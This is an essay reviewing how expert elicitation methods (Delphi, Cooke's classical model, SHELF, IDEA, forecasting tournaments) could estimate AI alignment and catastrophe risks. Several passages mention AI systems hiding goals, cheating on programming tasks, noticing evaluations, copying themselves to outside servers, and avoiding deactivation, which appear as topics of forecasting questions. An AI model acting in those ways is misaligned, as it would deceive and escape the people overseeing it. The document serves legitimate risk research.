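An alignment panel should set its rule for what counts as agreement before collecting answers, and print the full distribution of answers beside each verdict. Readers who prefer another rule could then apply it themselves.

The panel agreed most at the ends of the scale. It reached consensus on 81% of the ratings for actors and risks where the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where the median was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and are more uncertain about moderate cases.

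Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A median of 5 requires at least half the panel to answer 5, so the group must be fairly united. A median of 3 can come from a panel that agrees the vulnerability is moderate, or from one split evenly between people who think it is high and people who think it is low. Divided panels therefore tend to have medians near the middle of the scale.

Experts mostly agreed on who should deal with the risks. They gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. Saeri and colleagues think that experts who disagree about vulnerability differ largely over facts, while those who disagree about responsibility differ largely over values. The comments partly support this. One panelist compared AI to a knife and argued that users become more responsible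 at some point, because a manufacturer who had to prevent every crime would make only blunt knives. But the same panelist also made a factual claim, that nobody can trace a particular case of discrimination to a particular training choice.

The study had no consensus rule for severity because experts gave distributions instead of single ratings. The headline probabilities of catastrophe are therefore averages and don't show that the panel agreed on them.

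### What changed between rounds

Unlike an ordinary survey, a Delphi lets people revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues publish no analysis of how the ratings changed from round to round, so readers can't tell whether the feedback changed the panel's opinion, brought the ratings closer together or had very little effect. They also don't compare the 58 people who left with the 214 who finished. Their data are public, so other researchers could do both analyses.

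Dropouts can shift an average even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and another 20 put it at 2%, for an average of 16.4%. If the 20 sceptics leave before the next round, the average rises to 20%, and it would look as though discussion had made the panel more worried.

The published comments show that some panelists reconsidered their ratings. One raised their severity scores for competitive dynamics after reading others' comments, because they concluded that racing could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Another moved education from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents. Others read the comments and kept their ratings. The team selected these excerpts to illustrate patterns of reasoning, so the excerpts can't show how common either response was.

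The comments also revealed that one question had failed, which was not clear from the ratings alone. Panelists gave the welfare of AI systems low severity ratings, but several explained that the scale covered only harm to people and institutions. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts and warned against reading them as evidence that AI welfare is unimportant.

### Threats without methods

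The study is more useful for learning which dangers worry risk specialists than for choosing between alignment methods. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than AI experts in general. Their misalignment category is also very broad, ranging from an AI that exploits a flaw in its training task to one that seeks power. The panel rated the category as a whole, so the results can't show whether experts doubt that models will acquire dangerous goals, that they will hide them, or that people will fail to stop them.

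Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which measures would be effective, and they left "pragmatic mitigations" vague because a more specific description might have anchored the answers. The fall from about 17% to 9% therefore doesn't necessarily show confidence that alignment methods work. They say that larger falls may mean that experts find a risk easier to reduce, that work on it is already under way, or that the starting figure was higher and had further to drop.

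On the team's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes further, saying that experts "point to three implications", including that risks this large demand stronger controls. The team inferred these implications from the ratings. They may be sensible, but the panel did not rate them.

The fall is hard to interpret because panelists could have reached the same number for different reasons. One panelist thought that methods for controlling AI systems and detecting hidden goals might prevent a catastrophe, but attributed much of the reduction to slower AI progress and to rules that force companies to adopt basic internal security. Another could have assumed that alignment training would improve.

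Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi on how effective and practical different mitigations are, and suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements their study did not resolve. An alignment version would need to name each method, the threat model it addresses and the systems it would apply to. For example, it could ask how likely a particular monitoring method is to catch a model trying to copy itself to an outside server, first for current models and then for much stronger ones. Panelists who expected a slowdown would then have to give different answers from those who expected better monitoring.

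## How does structured elicitation turn expert judgement into probabilities?

Structured elicitation is a fixed protocol for getting probabilities or quantities from experts and combining them. Its strictest versions check whether experts who are 90% sure turn out to be right nine times in ten. Delphi panels seldom do this, and they usually give every expert's number the same weight.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) distinguishes two ways to turn many experts' answers into one. The organisers can combine the answers with a mathematical rule, or the experts can talk until they agree. Cooke's classical model uses a rule, the Sheffield framework uses discussion, and the IDEA protocol uses both.

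### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the late 1980s. In this model, organisers ask experts the questions they want answered, along with seed questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. They use the seed questions to score the experts.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a 5% quantile, a 50% quantile (the median) and a 95% quantile. Suppose an expert is asked what percentage of test runs will show a new AI model breaking a certain rule, and answers 2, 6 and 20. This expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 2, even odds that it is above or below 6, and a 5% chance that it is above 20.

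The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle ones and 5% in the highest. The organisers count the actual shares, s₁ to s₄, and measure how far they are from these ideal shares, p₁ to p₄:

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

They multiply D by twice the number of seed questions. A standard statistical table (for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) then gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This probability is the calibration score, and higher is better. The calculation for four experts, with ten seed questions, is as follows.

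| Share of true answers in each bin | D | 20 × D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.149 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.751 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because 5% of ten is half a question, so no one can match the expected proportions exactly. The expert who scored 0.002 is badly overconfident, since six of the ten true answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only one should have.

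The expert who scored 0.55 gave ranges wide enough to contain every answer and lost few points for it, so ten questions are much better at exposing overconfidence than excessive caution. The score of 0.39 belongs to a hypothetical expert in Hanea and Nane's example, who gives the same ranges as the top scorer but gets four medians exactly right. An answer equal to the median counts towards the bin below it, so this expert's greater accuracy lowers the score. They conclude that differences between respectable scores mean little, and that it is more useful to check whether a score is above or below a threshold such as 0.05. Of 322 experts in studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05. Hanea and Nane also recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical one-day workshop.

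Calibration alone would reward people for being vague, so the organisers also calculate an information score. They take the range of all the experts' answers, add a margin of 10% at each end, and measure how much more concentrated an expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that range. The formula is the same as for D, but it compares the expert's probabilities (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) with the fraction of the range that each bin covers. If the range with its margins runs from 0 to 100, answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.

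An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Suppose the expert with the calibration score of 0.83 has an information score of 0.55, and the overconfident expert has one of 1.14. Their products are about 0.46 and 0.002, so the well-calibrated expert gets more than 99% of the weight. The organisers also choose a cutoff for calibration and give no weight to anyone below it. With a cutoff, experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they believe. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

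The method works best for quantities. Hanea and Nane note that scoring experts on yes-or-no events requires a different formula and many more seed questions, and that few people have tried it. An alignment panel would therefore do better to ask how often a model will do something than whether it will do it at all.

### The Sheffield framework and IDEA

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). The experts start with a dossier of the evidence. Each of them privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median, and the quartiles, which together with the median divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers to the group, and the experts explain why they differ. Next, they try to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing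 the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to this distribution and points out what the curve implies, and the group adjusts the curve until it looks right.

Face-to-face discussion is good at clearing up misunderstandings, which caused many of the disagreements between safety researchers in the TASTE experiment. But SHELF doesn't use seed questions to weight the experts, so a persuasive member with poor judgement can have a lot of influence. It also asks for a single distribution, which is reasonable when the experts differ over details. If they disagree about whether an AI takeover is possible, the agreed distribution would probably be a compromise that few of them find convincing.

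IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them alone. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. An expert might give a best guess of 6%, a range from 2% to 20%, and 80% confidence in that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, because they don't have to work out where a 95% quantile should be.

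IDEA suits alignment better than SHELF because it records each person's judgement after they have heard the others. IDEA does not require seed questions, though organisers can add them.

### Experts on melting ice

Climate scientists have tested Cooke's method on a problem that, like alignment, has important outcomes far outside anything they have observed. In 2013, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published an elicitation on how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise sea level. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts, 13 at a meeting in Washington and nine near London.

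For each ice sheet, the experts estimated how much snow would accumulate, how much meltwater would run off, and how much ice would flow into the sea. They did this for two levels of warming and four dates between 2050 and 2300. They also answered 16 seed questions. A typical one, from the earlier study, asked for the average gain or loss of ice on Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/2010.

Bamber and colleagues left out the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. The calibration scores of the other 20 ranged from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001. The expert with the best calibration had the lowest information score on the seed questions, meaning the least precise answers, while the three with the highest information scores all had calibration scores below 0.001. Eight experts passed a cutoff of 0.01, and two of those eight got 58% of the weight.

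The table gives the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 with 5°C of warming, excluding the continuation of the trend from 2000 to 2010.

| Experts included | Weights | Ice sheets assumed independent? | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | Equal | Yes | 81 cm | 177 cm |
| The two best calibrated | By performance | Yes | 51 cm | 130 cm |
| The eight above the cutoff | Equal | No | 46 cm | 179 cm |
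| The eight above the cutoff | By performance | No | 43 cm | 170 cm |

Weighting the eight experts who passed by their performance hardly changed the result. Choosing whose answers to count seems to have mattered much more. Someone who distrusts the seed questions could therefore use answers from the same meetings to defend a median far above the published one.

The American and European panels met separately but arrived at similar medians for 2100 (48 cm and 42 cm, each with its own best weighting), which is somewhat reassuring. Removing any single expert or seed question also changed the scores very little. These checks show that the procedure is stable, but they can't show that people who are good at estimating recent changes in glaciers are also good at predicting Antarctica in 2300. The results do at least reflect how little the eight experts knew about that year. Their 90% range, with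 5°C of warming, runs from a fall of 9 cm to a rise of 9.66 metres.

The "independent" column matters for alignment too. Bamber and colleagues asked the experts how likely one process was to be extreme if another was. When they used these answers, the 95% quantile for 2300 was 966 cm, compared with 823 cm if the three ice sheets behaved independently. The steps in a threat model can also depend on each other. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance that training produces a dangerous goal, a 10% chance that a model hides such a goal, and a 10% chance that people fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. But if the experts think each later step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is 2.5%, which is 25 times higher. Whoever runs the panel therefore has to ask for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

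### Do performance weights work?

Performance weights did better than equal weights in most studies that compared them. Hanea and Nane looked at 63 elicitations with at least ten seed questions. The performance-weighted answer was clearly better calibrated in 51% of them and the equally weighted answer in 8%, with no clear difference in the rest. The performance-weighted answer was also more informative in the great majority. This comparison is biased towards performance weights, because it tests them on the same seed questions used to set them.

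A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the others. *A commentary on “How to interpret expert judgment assessments”* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) cites a study that did this for 62 elicitations and found that performance weights did better overall. In a similar test on 33 elicitations from after 2006, performance weights did better in 26.

Much of the improvement in best guesses is available without weighting experts by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed answers from 530 experts to 580 seed questions. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, using the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 43%, and using the median of the equally weighted distribution improved them by 29%. So about two-thirds of the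 gain came from averaging whole distributions, which any panel can do.

Hanea and Nane acknowledge that part of the profession still doesn't accept Cooke's method. They agree that equal weights often produce good best guesses, but argue that performance weights are better for describing uncertainty. Some organisers are also uneasy about inviting an expert and then giving that person's answers a weight of zero. Hanea and Nane reply that such experts still help determine the range of values considered, and that others have often contributed the same knowledge.

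A more serious objection is that all these tests use seed questions. They show that people who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others of the same kind, but not that those people are also better on the questions the organisers care about. Hanea and Nane describe this as one of the method's main assumptions. They would like to know whether the choice of weights has ever led to a better decision, but they don't think anyone can find out. Many of the favourable results also come from Cooke and his collaborators.

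### What an average can hide

Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the 2013 ice-sheet study and proposed a "consensus distribution". Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that this amounted to averaging the experts' quantiles, which can give badly misleading results. If one expert gives quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 for some percentage, and another gives 75, 85 and 95, averaging the quantiles gives 40, 50 and 60. This looks like a confident estimate, but it is centred on values that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions instead would produce two separate humps, so readers could see that the experts disagree. When Bamber and his co-authors tested averaging quantiles on 33 expert panels, the result failed the usual 5% test of calibration in 18 of them.

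Averaging the experts' single probabilities hides any split in the panel, and can produce a figure that none of them believes. Suppose half the panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the other half puts it at 50%. The mean is 25.5%. Another common rule, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 9%. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The square root of 1/99 × 1 is about 0.10, or odds of roughly 1 to 10.

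The two rules also react very differently to extreme answers. Here the sceptical half lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.01%.

| Rule | Half say 1%, half say 50% | Half say 0.01%, half say 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The change barely moves the mean, but the other rule then gives an answer nine times lower. The median is no safer, because on a panel of 11 that splits six to five, one person who changes sides can move it from 1% to 50%.

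A minister who has to decide today and has no idea which half of the panel is right could still sensibly act as if the chance were 25.5%. But that figure describes the minister's uncertainty after hearing the panel, and reporting it as what the experts think would be misleading. The same caution applies to the average that Saeri and colleagues published for misalignment.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke say that when experts fall into "two schools of thought" whose ranges don't overlap, organisers should normally go back to them, because the question may be ambiguous or the experts may know different things. This is good advice for alignment. If the split remains after the organisers clarify the question, they should publish both groups' answers and reasons.

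### Risk models for AI-assisted hacking

The most developed use of structured elicitation for AI concerns cybercrime. A project led by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). Each model estimates how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

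The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to an IDEA panel, and nine accepted. These nine worked on only one of the models, in which criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). Each question described a task from a standard test of AI hacking ability. The experts had to estimate how much an AI system would help the criminals if this were the hardest task it could do. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to provide about 50 sets of estimates. They did this twice, and people with excellent forecasting records ran an online discussion between the two rounds.

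The researchers then simulated many attacks, taking all the numbers for each simulation from one randomly chosen expert so that they never combined one person's optimism about success rates with another's pessimism about damage. They also asked experts for the probability of each step given that the previous step had succeeded. An alignment panel could copy both features.

The experts' answers had some problems. Some experts whose estimates were far from everyone else's gave wider ranges, as might be expected, but others hardly adjusted theirs. One expert ignored the starting figure and gave a number three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Estimates of the number of attackers or the size of the damage varied much more than estimates of probabilities, and a few high answers pulled the average loss above the middle half of the simulated results.

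Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can identify precisely where they disagree, which would be a good reason to do the same in alignment. In their method paper, they write that the method should also apply to loss of control over AI. So far they have tested it on hacking, where they could start from records of past attacks, but there are no such records for loss of control.

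### Language models as experts

A shortage of suitable people limits all these methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, notes that few experts know both a field of risk and how AI is developed, and that elicitation is expensive. For this reason, Murray and colleagues, who needed thousands of estimates, also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. These simulated experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for eight of the nine attack models, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

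On the ransomware model, where the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, and sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI than from a less capable one.

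*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) examined the idea more thoroughly. It gave the same evidence to five invented experts, each played by a language model, and asked each for an estimate with reasons. Another language model summarised the answers, and the five experts then revised them. The study mainly used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel of models on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a hacking test and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. The estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other scores. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and tests, the estimates became nearly worthless, so the models were using the evidence and not just spotting patterns in the numbers.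 But the models' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. In one, about AI help with writing malware, two human panels had differed by 16.6 points on average, while the GPT panel differed from one of them by 5 points. In the ice sheet study, both models' estimates were close to the human medians in some cases and far from them in others. For 2050 with high warming, the models estimated about 65 mm, compared with the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

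The most instructive mistake occurred in the ransomware study. The worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the size of the ransom, and the human experts started from $550,000. In each AI panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth expert on the Claude panel read the question correctly and estimated $575,000. After seeing the summary, it cut this to $275,000 on the grounds that its estimate was an outlier. The feedback had removed the correct answer from the panel, but anyone who looked only at the final round would have seen growing agreement.

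Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning, clarified the question and ran the panel again. This time every member's initial estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Doing this with human experts would have taken weeks. All the reported experiments cost about $530. So language models are already useful for testing questions before a human panel sees them and showing which estimates would change when new evidence arrives.

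Invented experts played by language models are a poor substitute for a range of opinion. In the ransomware study, answers from different invented experts on the same model differed by 2.4 points before the feedback and 0.5 points after it. Answers from the same invented expert on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Five invented experts on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and the spread of their answers greatly understates the uncertainty. In alignment, a panel on whether AI systems hide their intentions could also hardly rely on AI systems' own answers, particularly if the systems were trained by companies with a stake in the result.

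### Seed questions about systems nobody has built

In one way, alignment is well suited to Cooke's method. Developers and government institutes test new models every few months and publish the results, so organisers could write plenty of seed questions whose answers will soon be known. For example, before the UK AI Security Institute tests the next Claude model, experts could estimate how often the model will consider that it might be in an alignment evaluation. They could also estimate how often a new model will cheat on a set of programming tasks, or what share of planted misbehaviour a monitoring system will catch. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions in advance, and organisers can score the predictions quickly. Hanea and Nane consider such predictions, within the experts' own subject, the best kind of seed question.

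The most important questions, however, concern much stronger systems. Hanea and Nane define a subject narrowly. If the real question is about salmonella in the whole of the Netherlands, they regard seed questions about salmonella in Dutch provinces as coming from a neighbouring subject. They add that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate to such subjects. By this standard, questions about next year's model are only distantly related to questions about an AI system that could outwit its developers. The form of the question can also matter. In a couple of studies, the people who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

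Seed questions may also fail to distinguish between the people who disagree most. Two researchers who disagree about whether today's results apply to much stronger systems may still expect the same behaviour from the next model. If both follow the published tests closely, they may answer every seed question almost identically and get nearly the same score. The scores would then be no help in judging which of them is right about stronger systems.

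If the two did get different scores, it might be because one had read more test reports. Cooke's formula can turn a modest difference in scores into a very large difference in weight, as it did when two glaciologists got more than half of the total weight. An alignment panel's estimate of the chance of a takeover could therefore come mainly from two people who are good at predicting test results.

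Organisers could measure part of this problem by asking for predictions about models one, two and three years ahead, then checking whether the people who did best on the nearest questions also did best on the later ones. If the ranking held up as models became much more capable, organisers would have more reason to trust it a little further ahead. Until somebody does this, performance weights make sense for questions about the next generation or two of models. For questions about much stronger systems, equal weights are easier to defend, provided the panel publishes every member's answer and seed score so that readers can try other weights.

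## Do AI experts forecast well, and does argument bring them closer?

Performance weights would be easier to justify if people who predict AI well in the short run also agreed about its long-run dangers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, let researchers check this. The 169 participants included 89 experts on AI or other threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over periods of up to two years.

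Over four stages, participants wrote forecasts with reasons, discussed them in online teams and revised them. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers also offered bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups differed more about AI than about any other threat, and few people, even among the most active, changed their minds.

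Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. The researchers note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people would forecast the same way. But the same participants also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run, which that expectation wouldn't explain.

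Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that written comment threads could ever handle such a complex subject. Just over half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament was a fairly weak test of whether argument can change minds.

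The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI can't explain someone's opinion about nuclear war, so part of the gap probably comes from general views about how fragile the world is.

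### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
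| The score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. The experts' lead on the four questions may be weaker evidence of skill than four independent results would be, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

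The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated carbon capture by more. Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, but both groups expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This would help explain why the experts did better on AI, so their better results may not reflect a better understanding of it.

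Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which suited these rules.

The experts' advantage was clearest on AI, where they had given the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. One of the remaining questions, to be settled in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

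These results give some reason to weight AI experts more heavily than superforecasters on questions about what AI will soon be able to do. But weighting can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, because if every forecast underestimates the pace of progress, their average will too. An alignment panel should therefore publish how far its members' earlier forecasts missed, and in which direction, so that readers can adjust the new ones.

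The scores are a much weaker reason to favour anyone's estimate of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, so organisers would have no particular reason to expect a better estimate of extinction risk from weighting the tournament's participants by their scores. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing the right group would have.

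Only 38 questions have been scored, and many of them had nothing to do with AI. A relationship may still appear when the questions for 2030 resolve. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the questions that divide them and ways to test those questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in detail in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

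The organisers chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers selected people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups does not measure how divided the wider field is.

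The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

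The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. The same participant held the median estimate among the 11 concerned participants at the start and at the end, and lowered it from 25% to 20% because people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than the participant had expected. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to react. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, and three of those six gave reasons of this kind. None raised theirs.

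A few sceptics raised their estimates in response to arguments. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period when AI systems would be gaining control over people but not yet be clearly superior. But other sceptics lowered their estimates, and the group's overall estimate barely changed.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. When the organisers asked everyone afterwards for the best arguments on each side, the concerned participants listed much the same sceptical arguments as the sceptics did, and the sceptics gave the arguments for concern nearly as well. Unlike many of the safety researchers in the TASTE experiment, these participants understood the opposing case and still rejected it.

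### What a crux is worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. To compare the best ones, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each person could expect to learn from the answer to each crux.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at p, and the chance that the answer to a crux question will be yes at q. The expert would change the estimate to a after a yes and to b after a no. The value of the question is then:

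value = q × D(a, p) + (1 − q) × D(b, p)

D(a, p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

D measures the distance between the new estimate and the old one, and is the same kind of measure that Cooke's method uses to score calibration. The average of a and b, weighted by how likely each is, must equal p, because someone who expects to become more worried on balance should already be more worried. The organisers therefore asked only for q and a, and calculated b.

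An expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and think a test is equally likely to find a dangerous ability or not. The expert would go up to 30% if the test found it and down to 10% if it didn't. The distances from 20% to these two forecasts are 0.028 and 0.037, so the question's value is their average, 0.032. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have the maximum value, 0.500, and the test provides about 6.5% of that.

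| Question | Chance of yes | Estimate after yes | Estimate after no | Value | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the test find the ability? | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.032 | 6.5% |
| Will a shocking accident occur? | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 0.012 | 2.3% |
| Will the catastrophe happen? | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.500 | 100% |

If the accident happened, it would change the expert's mind far more than the test would, but it is so unlikely that the expert should expect to learn less from asking about it. An assessment needs both high-value questions, which show where research is likely to be informative, and questions about improbable events, which show what should cause alarm.

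Two people can each learn a lot from the answer to a question without moving closer to agreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question by this measure was whether the testing organisation METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

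One sceptic, called Blake in the study, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and one concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If METR didn't find them, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Their combined estimate of the chance that METR would find them was 22%, so on average the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, learning METR's result would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

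The best crux they found would therefore narrow the disagreement mostly if nothing alarming happened, because the concerned would then worry less. Some sceptics would react much more strongly than Blake to bad news. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but this person saw only a 1% chance of that.

The 5% figure is an estimate for one question, so it doesn't show that near-term evidence can settle only 5% of the dispute. The organisers didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. The figure also depends on how likely people think the evidence is. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, so a confident sceptic will always expect to learn little. That person may still change their mind a great deal if the improbable thing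 happens.

People may also disagree about what an answer means once they have it. For example, the UN Panel and Tucker and colleagues drew different lessons from the same OpenAI incident. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that sceptics may imagine a "yes" that is only technically true, while concerned participants imagine something much worse.

### Where the disagreement lay

Each group's most valuable question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates at all. For the median pair, learning the answer would be expected to widen the gap by about 10%. An assessment written only by alignment researchers might likewise persuade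 only readers who already trusted the panel.

The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from the answers to several popular questions, such as whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 or whether the government would require tests before AI systems were released. But each group had only 11 people, so much of the ranking below the top few questions may be due to chance.

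The groups disagreed strongly about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. But participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, because it would mean very powerful AI existed. Eight said it would make catastrophe less likely, often because it would suggest people had kept the AI under control. The other four said it would make no difference.

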